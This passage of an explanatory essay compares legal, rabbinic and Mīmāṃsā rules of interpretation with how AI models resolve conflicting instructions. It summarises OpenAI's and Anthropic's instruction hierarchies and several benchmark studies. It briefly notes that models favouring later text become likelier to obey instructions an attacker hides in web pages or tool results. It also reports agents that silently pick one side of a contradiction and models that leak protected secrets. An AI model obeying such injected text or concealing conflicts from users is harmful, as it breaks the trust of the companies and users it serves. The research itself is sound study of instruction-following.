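If the blank is 1, a single scale of seriousness explains the whole table, with goring more serious than eating and damage on the victim's land more serious than damage in public. If the blank is 0, goring creates liability only in public and eating only on the victim's land, so the reader needs two separate explanations. The model therefore fills in 1, and the owner must pay.

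An opponent can weaken the argument by adding a column in which eating creates liability and goring does not. A single scale then cannot explain the table, whatever value fills the blank. The rabbis objected to such arguments in much the same way, by pointing to some respect in which the supposedly lesser case was stricter. But a table with only zeros and ones cannot settle the dispute between Rabbi Tarfon and the Sages, because they agreed that the owner owed something and disagreed about whether it was half or all of the damage.

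Abraham, Gabbay and Schild also built a deontic logic for the Talmud. Ciabattoni and colleagues note that it uses intuitionistic logic, in which disproving "not φ" does not prove φ, and that it has a separate mechanism for resolving conflicts between obligations. The Vienna group chose classical logic, which allows that inference, because a Sanskrit author wrote that when two alternatives contradict each other, denying one makes the other known.

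### Before the first formula

A person has to turn sentences into symbols before any of these systems can process them. Freschi and colleagues divide the Mīmāṃsā principles into those for finding and delimiting commands, those about the Sanskrit language, and those about duty, and they formalized only the last group. They add that some of the other distinctions disappear in logical notation. For example, "sacrifice with an animal" means one animal, while "wipe the cup" means every cup. A logician has to know this before writing either formula and can't learn it from the formula.

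The command to sacrifice an animal shows how much depends on this step. The derivation from the specificity rule gives a sensible answer, but Gulisano reports that Mīmāṃsā authors preferred to avoid the conflict. They took the ban to cover only harm that a person does for his own advantage, so it never applied to the rite. A third reading treats the command to sacrifice as a recommendation, which also removes the conflict, but the sacrificer still breaks the ban and suffers the penalty. A program can work out what follows from each reading, but it cannot choose between the last two by counting conflicts, because neither produces any. Gulisano concludes that such choices need arguments about language and the rest of the text.

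The travel company's prompt raises the same difficulty when a French customer asks about a refund and her luggage in one message. If the formulas describe the language of the whole reply, the narrower refund line overrides the broader one and the model answers everything in French. If there are separate formulas for the refund terms and the luggage advice, only the refund terms are in French. The specificity rule works correctly in both cases. To apply the ban on discussing "airlines, hotels and other providers", the program would need to be told whether a bus company is a provider, and whoever told it would already have decided the case.

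## What rules do models follow now when they read instructions?

OpenAI and Anthropic write their rules for reading instructions in ordinary prose and train their models to follow them. Several of these rules resemble ones that judges, rabbis and Mīmāṃsā scholars used. In tests, though, models often handle conflicting instructions in ways that no published rule recommends, such as following whichever comes first in a message.

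### OpenAI's filter

OpenAI released a new edition of its *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the update was made because models now take more consequential actions and so need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new edition updates the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its instruction hierarchy, and adds a subsection on how earlier conversations and saved memories should inform a model's view of what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about hard cases.

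The edition that OpenAI (2025) published the previous October sets out the ranking in detail. Root rules rank highest, and no message can override them. They are followed by OpenAI's other rules, the instructions of the company that deploys the model, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can displace. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. Courts also let the higher-ranking source prevail, as the Supreme Court did in *Marbury v. Madison*.

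A model should first collect every instruction that might apply. It should then discard any that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher-ranking instruction, any that a later instruction of equal rank has replaced, and any that look like mistakes, as when a user seems to have left out a "not".

Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction can replace an earlier one. This is the later-in-time rule, and OpenAI limits it much as American courts do. Judges presume that a new law repeals nothing it doesn't mention. Similarly, a model that can't tell whether a user has changed the subject should lean towards assuming that what she said earlier still applies. Only an explicit instruction can override some of OpenAI's defaults, while an implied one can override guidelines. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

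The rule is less clear when two conflicting lines are in the same message. OpenAI first tells the model to ignore an instruction that conflicts with "a later instruction at the same authority", but a few paragraphs on it applies the rule only to an instruction in a later message. The difference matters to the French customer because the travel company wrote all its lines in one message. Under the broader wording, the refund line overrides the English line because it comes second, and the reverse order would give the opposite result. Under the narrower wording, neither line overrides the other. The narrower wording makes more sense, because someone who writes a prompt in one sitting has not changed her mind between the first line and the second. A specificity rule would give the customer her terms in French whatever the order, but OpenAI's account of which instructions apply doesn't include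 one.

If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. Most root rules are prohibitions, so doing nothing will usually comply with both. Scalia and Garner would likewise give effect to neither of two irreconcilable provisions. The rabbinic preference for positive commands over prohibitions would instead favour acting.

OpenAI requires that a model not let lower-ranking text, including its own earlier replies, influence how it interprets a higher-ranking principle. OpenAI is guarding against users who try to argue a model into a reading that suits them. The rule departs from ordinary legal practice, in which a court's reading of a statute generally stands. Without precedents, a model is free to correct an earlier misreading, but it also can't give weight to an earlier reading that was good.

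### Letter, spirit and the average user

OpenAI wants its models to consider the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording. In one example, a company has told the model only that it is an agent for an app that gives users recipes and culinary advice, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The company's words don't forbid an answer, but OpenAI wants the model to decline because the request goes against the spirit of the instruction. The model would be extending the instruction to a case its words don't mention, as the child did by keeping the dog from the butter.

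Anthropic gives a similar example with the opposite result. If a company's prompt is about customer service for a software product and a user asks a general coding question, Anthropic thinks the model can typically help, since the company would probably want it to. The two examples are compatible because coding is close to the company's business, while sport is not close to cooking. Like purposivists, both developers tell the model to ask what the company would want.

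OpenAI also limits how far a model may go in serving a purpose. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never contact them itself. Before a long task, the model and the user should agree on what the model may spend and when it must stop to ask. The model must then keep to those limits even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. This rule is stricter than the standard most people applied to Barrett's babysitter.

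When a request is unclear, OpenAI recommends that the model give an answer that works on several readings, or make a safe guess and state its assumptions, and ask a question where appropriate. The model should usually ask before taking an action with serious consequences if the user may have made a mistake. It should avoid trivial questions by assuming that the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want. Mīmāṃsā scholars reasoned the same way when a command named no reward and they supplied heaven, because everyone wants happiness. Sometimes the model can reduce the harm from a wrong guess. If a user wants old promotional emails deleted, OpenAI suggests offering to archive them instead, so that she can recover any she needs.

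Anthropic ranks three sources of instructions, which it calls principals: itself, the companies that deploy its models, and users. It also writes detailed guidelines on matters such as medical advice. Anthropic wants its models to put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, but the guidelines should never conflict with its constitution as a whole. A detailed guideline therefore yields to the broader document, just as the act of 1789 yielded to the US Constitution. When a company gives two conflicting instructions, Anthropic tells the model to lean towards the more cautious one. The Sāṅkhya school similarly ranked prohibitions above prescriptions. This rule doesn't help with the French customer's refund, because neither language is safer than the other.

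Long documents like these also need interpretation. Where the constitution is unclear, Anthropic asks its models to choose the reading that makes the whole most coherent, based on the text, Anthropic's explanations and their understanding of Anthropic's intentions. Mīmāṃsā scholars and rabbis also looked for the reading that made their texts consistent, because they believed the texts already were. Anthropic instead asks its models to supply some of the coherence.

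OpenAI distinguishes instructions from other text in its *Model Spec*, as Mīmāṃsā scholars distinguished commands from praise. The document opens with OpenAI's goals, including to benefit humanity. OpenAI explains that this preamble is not a direct instruction, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own.

System prompts reveal much less about their purpose. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes them as dry and fairly straightforward. It quotes a line from the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that tells the model to leave out bullet points and headers if a person asks for minimal formatting. The travel company's four lines are similar, and none gives a reason.

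OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that the company now uses to measure how well the models follow it. Independent researchers have concentrated on conflicts between instructions, where it is easier to check which one a model followed.

### Position, role and label

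When a company's instructions conflict with a user's in ordinary use, it is hard to tell why a model follows one side, because a system prompt differs from a user's message in three ways at once. It usually comes first, the software marks it as the company's, and its wording often identifies it as policy. Laddha and colleagues call these differences position, role and label, and built a benchmark called WhoWins to separate them. It has 1,080 short scenarios, such as choosing where to write a file or which tool to call first, each with up to five mutually exclusive instructions.

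The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. They tested the effect of role by sending a company policy in either the real system message or a user message, with the same label above it. They tested the effect of position by placing the policy before or after the line it conflicted with. In another test, they put a user's instruction and a saved note into either one message or two, in both orders.

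They tested 14 models that anyone can download: five from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, seven from its Qwen 3.5 family, and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. They ran each Qwen model with and without written reasoning before the answer, which gave 26 configurations in total and about 1.9 million replies. A program checked which instruction each reply had followed. The percentages below leave out replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

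| How often this line won | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines in the same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Company policy, sent before a conflicting line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

When instructions within one message conflicted, every model usually followed the first. When the conflict was between messages, the model families behaved differently. Qwen 3 mostly followed the later message, even when the earlier one was the company's policy. The gpt-oss models followed the company's policy in most conflicts, probably because OpenAI had trained them to rank it above the user's instructions. That explanation is uncertain, since gpt-oss also uses a different chat format and the study included only two of its models.

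When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models followed a policy sent first less often when it was in the real system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. This happened in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The cause may be the tool descriptions, which the chat formats place beside the policy in the system message. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which gave the model no tools for the task. On gpt-oss, sending the policy in its official place helped by 11 to 26 points in the other kinds of task.

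Most of the instructions were single, artificial lines in English. When the researchers put some of them inside realistic text, the rate at which the gpt-oss models followed a company policy sent first fell by 15 to 30 points. The researchers did not test models that companies offer only as an online service, so their results are not direct evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

### First on the page

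The travel company put its English line before its refund line in the same message. If its model handled them the way these models handled conflicting lines, the French customer would probably get her refund terms in English. But the competing lines in WhoWins are equally specific, so the study does not show how often a model would recognise the refund line as an exception.

A preference for the first line reverses the later-in-time rule. Judges and Muslim jurists followed the later command because its author had spoken again, and they could establish this only from dates.

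The older traditions used position for other purposes. Jaimini used it to connect a formula with a rite, Ishmael used it to decide how far a general term extends, and the rabbis drew conclusions from adjacent commands. None of them let one command override another merely because it came first. English property law came closer. If two clauses of a deed could not be reconciled, the earlier one prevailed, while in a will the later one did. The deed rule applied because someone who has granted land in one clause can't take it back in the next, and the will rule because a will is supposed to record a person's last wishes. A company can revise its prompt whenever it likes, so neither reason applies to prompts.

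Qwen 3's preference for later messages is more like the later-in-time rule. Its models followed the later of two lines 17 to 29 points more often when that line came after the task than when both lines came before it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction. People do correct themselves that way, but the preference also makes the models more likely to follow text that an attacker has hidden in a web page or a tool result. A court applying the later-in-time rule first checks that the later command came from someone with the power to issue it.

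Order also matters when nobody has ranked the sources. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) tested conflicts between an agent's saved memories about a user and skill files, which contain a developer's standard procedures. In one scenario, a memory gives an old address for deploying an application and the skill file gives a new one. Across 52 scenarios and three downloadable models, the agents did not always follow the same source. Moving the skill file closer to the task made the agents follow it more often in conflicts about facts and procedures, but less often in conflicts about format. In 89% of the runs, the agent did not mention the contradiction. The models in WhoWins similarly did not mention conflicts between two sources. Following OpenAI's advice to state assumptions would have given users a chance to object.

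### Priorities written into the prompt

A company could try to avoid these difficulties by numbering its instructions in order of importance. Laddha and colleagues tested this by tagging each line with a priority from 1 to 6 and telling the model to follow the line with the lower number when lines conflict. Reasoning before answering helped most of the Qwen models, but not the smallest. Among replies from the largest, Qwen3.5-122B, that followed one of the competing lines, reasoning raised the share that followed the correct one from 76% to 95%.

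That figure overstates how well the models did, because it leaves out replies that followed none of the instructions. Qwen3.5-27B chose the right instruction in 99% of the replies that followed one, but in only 87% of all usable replies. The researchers concluded that no model they tested could keep even two priorities in order 95% of the time.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test called ManyIH-Bench. It has 853 tasks, half of them in programming, with up to 12 levels of priority. A typical programming task gives the model 12 style instructions, such as whether to indent with two spaces or four. Higher-priority instructions override about half of them. The prompt states how to resolve conflicts, including that the later of two equally ranked instructions takes precedence.

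The best of 13 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. A model fails a task if it breaks a single winning instruction or its program doesn't work, so a model with a low score may still get most individual conflicts right. For example, a model that got each of six instructions right 87% of the time, independently, would pass only about 43% of tasks. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

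Zhang and colleagues also compared programming tasks with 6, 8 and 12 levels, keeping the number of winning instructions the same. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points between the easiest and the hardest version. They attribute this to the growing number of levels, but the easiest version contained no conflicts and the hardest contained up to 11, so the conflicts may account for much of the drop.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, which passed 15.5% of the programming tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% at the highest setting. Two Claude models did worse at the low setting than with no reasoning. With reasoning off, they worked through each conflict in their replies, but at the low setting they stopped doing so.

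Some of the mistakes came from how the priorities were numbered rather than what they meant. Replacing ranks with scores in which the higher number wins lowered the results of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 8 points each on the programming tasks. In another test, the scores changed slightly but kept the same order, so that a 91 might become a 93. This should have made no difference, yet in five of six models it changed the result of at least 8% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. A judge who knows that the Constitution outranks a statute would not decide a case differently because someone had renumbered the two.

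### Before and after the conflict

Kariyappa and Suh divide the handling of conflicting instructions into three stages: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which one prevails, and writing a reply that carries out the decision. A wrong answer may therefore have little to do with how the model resolved the conflict. The researchers tested Google's Gemma-4-31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts between a system prompt and a user's final message, with up to eight harmless exchanges in between. When a reply broke the higher-ranking instruction, an AI evaluator used the model's written reasoning to identify which stage failed first.

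The models failed at different steps. When Qwen3.6 broke a rule on matters such as word counts or capital letters, and no exchanges separated the two conflicting instructions, it had usually found both and chosen the wrong one. In longer conversations, more of its failures came from overlooking the system prompt's instruction. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to protect secret information, it had usually reached the right decision in its reasoning first. A rule of interpretation could help only with the first kind of failure, choosing the wrong instruction.

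*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in JSON, a structured data format, or in plain prose. The researchers put one instruction from each pair in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. For comparison, they also put both in the user's message. Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction far more often when it came from the system prompt than in the comparison, while two of Meta's Llama models followed it less often. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, obeyed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. Even a model that nearly always follows the user may carry a detectable trace of the conflict.

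The researchers then examined Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity just before it began to reply. A simple statistical classifier used this activity to predict which side would win, with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only the kind of conflict and the phrasing of the prompts reached 80%. When the researchers altered the activity as the model wrote, compliance with the system prompt rose from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict. This suggests that the information about which side will win affects the choice, but it doesn't follow that the model represents which side ought to win.

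Kariyappa and Suh found that asking the model a separate question was a more practical remedy. In their test, the system prompt required English and the user asked for French. Gemma-4-31B kept to English in 62% of cases after one intervening exchange and in none after eight. But when asked whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length. They therefore had models review their own drafts and rewrite any that broke a higher-ranking instruction. On rules about wording and format, this removed 81% to 99% of the failures in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3, but replies took about 50% longer.

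Such a check would catch a model that switched to French because a user asked it to. It would not help with the French customer's refund, because the company's English line and its refund line have the same rank. The check would accept her refund terms in either language.

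## Do interpretive rules make readers agree?

In 1950 the American law professor Karl Llewellyn argued that almost every canon of statutory construction has another that would lead to the opposite result, and he listed the pairs. For example, a judge can hold that a list excludes whatever it omits or that its items are only examples, and can read a general word broadly or narrow it to fit its context. If Llewellyn was right, a judge can justify either outcome with a canon, and giving canons to an AI model would do little to make its readings predictable.

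Courts have used both sides of these pairs. In 1938 the highest court of Virginia held that a law against letting a "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose on enclosed land did not cover dogs or fowl, because the list omitted them. In 2019 a federal court considered a guideline for counting a defendant's past sentences, "including" certain minor ones that had not led to prison. The defendant argued that the guideline excluded sentences it didn't list, but the court disagreed.

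The other pair has a similar history. In 1993 the US Supreme Court read "use" of a firearm in its broad everyday sense and applied it to a man who had traded a gun for drugs. In 2003 Florida's Supreme Court read "concealment" narrowly because it appeared between "fraud" and "intentional misrepresentation", so a careless misdiagnosis did not count as concealment.

These cases don't prove that the choice was arbitrary. "Including" usually introduces examples, while a bare list of six farm animals looks complete. Perhaps most readers would have agreed with all four courts without knowing any canons.

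### Nearly seven thousand readers

Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, tested this with 180 real disputes. In each one, a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and preferred one reading to another. In 140 disputes, the judge relied on a canon from one of seven of Llewellyn's pairs, with ten disputes for each side of each pair. In the other 40, the judge relied on a dictionary, an earlier decision or his own reading.

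The readers were 4,533 members of the public and 2,373 lawyers, all in the United States. Each read eight short items that gave the legal text and asked how it applied to the facts. One item gave the Virginia law and asked whether it was unlawful to let a turkey run loose. Readers answered yes or no, said how confident they were, and estimated how many other people would agree. The lawyers could win up to $1,000 for accurate estimates.

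An average of 74.7% of the public and 77.3% of the lawyers chose the majority reading, whereas readers should have split about evenly if the opposing canons were equally good. A majority always includes at least half the readers, so these figures should be compared with what chance would produce. If the 200 or so members of the public per dispute had answered by tossing a coin, the average majority would have been about 53%. The two groups also favoured the same reading in 146 of the 180 disputes.

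The judges also did fairly well, matching the public's majority in 77.2% of the disputes and the lawyers' majority in 79.4%. Martínez concludes that judges generally make a sincere but imperfect attempt to find the plain meaning and don't just use canons to disguise their policy preferences. The study also found no sign that a judge's politics predicted the political direction of the outcome.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of Llewellyn's charge, but readers still disagree a lot. If a quarter of readers dissent in a dispute, two readers chosen at random will disagree 37.5% of the time. Martínez also chose only disputes in which a judge had called the meaning plain, and left out provisions that were very long or needed a lot of background knowledge. Readers might agree less about those harder texts.

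Readers were also poor judges of how contested a text was. Members of the public were 86.5% confident in their own answers on average, and lawyers 89.4%. Lawyers correctly predicted whether most other lawyers would share their reading in 73% of cases, but only 56% when predicting the public's view. Someone who finds their own system prompt clear may therefore be wrong about how others will read it.

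### Bad news for lists

Some canons matched readers' judgments much better than others. For each canon, the table gives the average share of readers who agreed with the judge in disputes where he relied on it.

| What the judge relied on | Public | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| "May" permits and "shall" obliges | 82.2% | 94.0% |
| A list excludes what it omits | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| A general word in a list keeps its breadth | 86.7% | 80.4% |
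| A closing phrase applies only to the last item | 43.3% | Over 50% |
| A general word in a list covers only similar things (ejusdem generis) | 38.7% | 44.8% |

The bottom row is relevant to the travel company's ban on discussing "airlines, hotels and other providers", which an American judge would limit to firms like airlines and hotels. Most readers opposed narrowing a list this way, whether the judges had narrowed it or refused to.

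The canon does describe how people read some lists. Martínez cites an earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse in which people took "gin, bourbon, vodka, tequila, rum, and other beverages" to exclude drinks like orange juice. The five spirits form an obvious class, but the lists in real disputes are often harder to classify. In one of Martínez's cases, a school banned knives, firearms and various other weapons, along with any other "tool, instrument or implement" capable of serious injury, and the court held that a sharpened pencil was not a weapon. Airlines and hotels also form a looser class than the five spirits, so the judge's reading of the company's ban is less certain than it seemed. The figures cover only ten disputes per canon, though, so they can't establish how people read lists in general.

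The study also can't show whether canons cause agreement, because its readers received no canons and most of the public had presumably never heard of ejusdem generis. Martínez accepts that a judge may decide what a text means by ordinary intuition and find a canon to support that reading afterwards. The canons would then describe how people already interpret texts, as a grammar book describes how they already speak.

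### Models as readers of the law

Martínez gave the same 180 disputes to AI models. The main comparison used seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to the reasoning model o3, and newer models have since surpassed them all. GPT-4 matched the public's majority in 140 disputes, one more than the judges did. Of the seven models, o3 matched the lawyers' majority most often, also in 140 disputes, three fewer than the judges. Models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek gave similar results.

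The models don't seem to have simply repeated court decisions from their training data. When Martínez asked them to name the case behind each item, they failed about 90% to 95% of the time, and they did equally well on the cases they couldn't name. In many disputes about ejusdem generis and closing phrases, their answers also matched the readers' rather than the judge's.

The models were especially good at predicting what the public would think. GPT-4 picked the public's majority reading in 73.7% of trials, compared with the lawyers' 56%. But when Martínez asked a model the same yes-or-no question 100 times, it gave its usual answer more than 95% of the time, even at the setting that makes replies most varied. A company might take this consistency to mean that a line is clear, even when a quarter of people would read it differently. Asking a model directly what percentage of people would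 say yes cut the error in its estimates by about half, and showing it a few disputes with the real percentages reduced the error further.

### Is a trampoline landscaping?

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that judges should not ask chatbots what legal words mean. They were responding to Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who did so in two cases in 2024. One case depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance contract, and ChatGPT's answer was that it could be.

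Waldon and his co-authors put Newsom's question to Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral, and got much the same answer. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model instead replied that installing a trampoline was not typically considered landscaping. The addition mentions the possibility of a "no" without arguing for it, and a judge could easily have written it without meaning to influence the result.

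Newsom's other case was about whether a robber had "physically restrained" someone. Ministral described physical force, ties and confinement when asked for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. When asked instead what "kinds of meanings" the phrase has, it listed six, including a feeling of being held back emotionally.

This test is weak on its own because it used one small model and one reply to each question, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. But Waldon and colleagues also cite broader work that suggests the same thing. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein re-examined a proposal to interpret contracts with language models and found that its results depended heavily on minor choices in the setup. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert told ChatGPT that its answer about the trampoline was wrong, and it changed its answer. When they repeated the original question, it gave the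 new answer with equal confidence.

Lee and Egbert also asked ChatGPT Newsom's question 100 times. It answered "yes" 68 times. In 18 replies it said a trampoline could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and in 14 it said the answer depended on certain conditions. This variation may still be compatible with Martínez's finding that models nearly always repeat themselves. None of the 100 replies was a flat "no", so a program that recorded only yes or no might have found hardly any variation.

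The effect of wording does not contradict Martínez's main result either, because a model can match most readers in 140 of 180 disputes and still change its answer in some of them when the question changes slightly. The average is useful to a researcher estimating how people read many texts, but much less useful to a judge with one case or a customer with one flight.

The travel company is at risk because its customers choose how to word their questions. One might ask, "Which bus goes into town?" and another, "I suppose you can't tell me about the bus?" If the model behaves as Ministral did, it could read the same ban more strictly for the second customer.

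### Measuring a split

A rule of interpretation might steady a model's readings, and the experiments by He and colleagues are the most direct test of that idea so far. They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is 0 when every reader gives the same answer and, for a yes-or-no question, 1 when readers split evenly. If a share p of the readers say yes and a share q say no, the formula is

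H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

Suppose five models judge whether a reply about the airport bus breaks the travel company's ban. If four say yes and one says no, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. The "yes" term is 0.8 × 0.32, or 0.26, and the "no" term is 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.46, for a total of 0.72 bits. If the models split three to two, the terms are 0.6 × 0.74 and 0.4 × 1.32, for a total of 0.97 bits.

A panel of five can therefore have an entropy of only 0, 0.72 or 0.97 on any one case. The first dissenter adds 0.72 and the second adds only 0.25. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the majority chose, so a panel where four models wrongly say yes gets the same score as one where four rightly say no.

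### Fifty-six rules and five models

The rules came from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, which is much shorter than the current one. He and his colleagues rewrote 56 of its principles as requirements, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." The cases came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. A panel of five downloadable models, two from Alibaba, two from Google and one from Meta, judged whether ChatGPT's reply in each conversation complied with a rule.

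For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. The models disagreed most about a rule that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed in 94% of cases, with an average entropy of 0.81. Because a panel of five can produce only a few entropy values, these figures imply that the models split three to two in about half of all cases.

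Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers rewrote the principles. Anthropic's originals told a model to choose the better of two replies, for instance the one that "most supports and encourages freedom". It makes sense to ask which of two replies does more to recognise equality, but it's much less clear whether a single reply about a spreadsheet formula has to recognise equality at all. A strict reader would say that the reply breaks the rule, and a relaxed one that the rule doesn't apply. Mīmāṃsā authors treated this kind of doubt separately, asking under what conditions a duty applies.

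He and colleagues also looked at how the models read rules by default. They told each model to read a rule narrowly, by its words alone, and then broadly, in light of its purpose. Where the two instructions produced opposite answers, they checked which one matched the answer the model had given without instructions. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, but the leaning varied by rule. They read a rule about minimising existential risks very broadly, while most of them read a ban on offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly. If a company doesn't tell its model how to interpret rules, the model will still read them in some default way, which may differ from one rule to the next.

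### Twelve strategies

The main experiment used 5,000 conversations and the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. He and colleagues gave the panel one interpretive strategy at a time. Ten of the twelve strategies came from specific canons, and the other two were the narrow and broad readings. The broad reading let a model depart from a rule's words, which went further than its source in Scalia and Garner's handbook. The handbook prefers a reading that serves the text's purpose only if the words allow it.

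The table shows the average entropy without a strategy, and with the strategies that left the least and the most disagreement.

| The reply must … | No strategy | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55: a list excludes what it omits | 0.79: follow the words alone |
| indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57: every word adds something | 0.71: three strategies tied |
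| show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43: a list excludes what it omits | 0.67: add nothing to the text |
| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40: serve the purpose, or reconcile the parts | 0.55: a list excludes what it omits |
| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42: reconcile the parts | 0.57: a repeated word keeps its meaning |

Of the 60 combinations of rule and strategy, 55 produced less disagreement than giving no strategy. Some of the differences were within the margin of error, but the general pattern is clear. No strategy was best for every rule. Treating lists as complete, for example, helped most with two rules and least with another.

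It is less clear why the strategies worked. Reconciling the parts of a text helped most with the rule "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", which has no conflicting parts to reconcile, so applying that canon can hardly be why the models agreed more. Perhaps the extra text made them all more lenient or all stricter. The prompts with a strategy also included a warning that many rules are ambiguous and that a judge has to resolve the ambiguity. The ordinary prompt lacked this warning, and He and colleagues didn't test it without a strategy, so it may account for some of the improvement.

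The choice of rules may also have made the strategies look more effective than they are. The researchers picked the five rules with the most disagreement under the ordinary prompt, so almost any other prompt had a good chance of reducing it. Rules on which the models already agreed would have been a harder test, since a strategy could only maintain that agreement or reduce it.

He and colleagues checked whether the strategies disturbed cases on which the panel had been unanimous. For each rule and strategy, they took the average fall in entropy in the cases where the models had disagreed and subtracted the average rise in the cases where they had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only the presumption that every word adds something scored above zero, although all twelve strategies had lowered average entropy across all cases. Both can be true because the models had disagreed in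 about 86% of the cases, and the subtraction gives the few unanimous cases as much weight as all the rest. The overall average is more useful to a developer who cares about overall agreement, while the subtracted score is more useful to one whose model already handles most cases well.

### Can fewer strategies cause more disagreement?

Restricting readers to a smaller set of strategies can raise the entropy, even when they follow their strategies perfectly. He and colleagues argue that it cannot, "since the sampling space is smaller", though they add that in practice a model may fail to follow its strategy.

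Suppose twelve readers each use a different strategy, and ten say a reply complies with a rule while two say it doesn't. The entropy of their verdicts is 0.65 bits. If a developer allows only two strategies, and happens to keep one from each side, the readers split evenly and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Removing strategies lowers disagreement if it removes the dissenters, but raises it if it removes members of the majority.

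The paper's appendix contains evidence of this. The researchers took a single model, started with the two strategies that disagreed most, and added others one by one. After the first three or four, new strategies added almost no disagreement. Later ones often reduced it, so removing them again would have increased it.

A single interpretive strategy guarantees agreement if there is only one reader and it always answers the same way, but the panel had five readers. Telling all five to add nothing to the text raised the entropy of the rule about human control from 0.64 to 0.67, because they could still disagree about what the text contained. Ginsburg's and Kagan's disagreement over the fish suggests that judges who all call themselves textualists have the same problem, since both relied on the words' context.

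### Who has to agree?

Disagreement between models was quite different from disagreement between strategies. The rule about equality divided the five models most, but when He and colleagues gave all twelve strategies to one model, Qwen2.5-32B, it was the most stable of the 56 rules, with an entropy of no more than 0.03.

The reverse happened with a rule that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. It had the third-highest entropy when one model applied the twelve strategies, but without a strategy, the five models agreed about it in 76% of cases.

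A likely explanation is that the models had different fixed views about whether a reply on an unrelated subject recognises equality, and no canon changed those views. If so, a company that tests its prompt on one model under many rules of interpretation may conclude that a line is perfectly clear, then see the behaviour change when it switches models.

### Rewriting the rule

Legislatures can also fix an unclear law by amending it. He and colleagues imitated this with the five rules that had produced the most disagreement across the twelve strategies. They had a small model rewrite each rule so that Qwen2.5-32B would reach the same answer under every strategy. In one method, they had the small model write ten new versions, kept the one with the least disagreement and repeated the process. In the other, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement and,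 to a lesser extent, for staying close to the original wording.

The best rewrites removed most of the disagreement. "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" became a requirement to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and the entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting. For the other four rules, entropy started between 0.265 and 0.345 and ended below 0.1. These improvements are much larger than those from the strategies, but the comparison isn't fair because the rewrites only had to work for one model.

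A rewrite can also produce agreement by changing what the rule requires. The rule to "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule not to "promote or condone" it, and its entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. (The paper's discussion reverses the direction of this change.) A strict reader would say a pancake recipe breaks the original rule, because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly complies with the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the meaning had survived. A Mīmāṃsā author would have disagreed, because the first version is an obligation and the second is a prohibition.

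The researchers' simpler method, which had no penalty for straying from the original, sometimes failed badly. It turned "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". The method chose this version because it produced the least disagreement, since anyone can tell whether a reply contains a song. Almost everyone who checked the new version thought the meaning had changed.

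### Agreeing on the wrong answer

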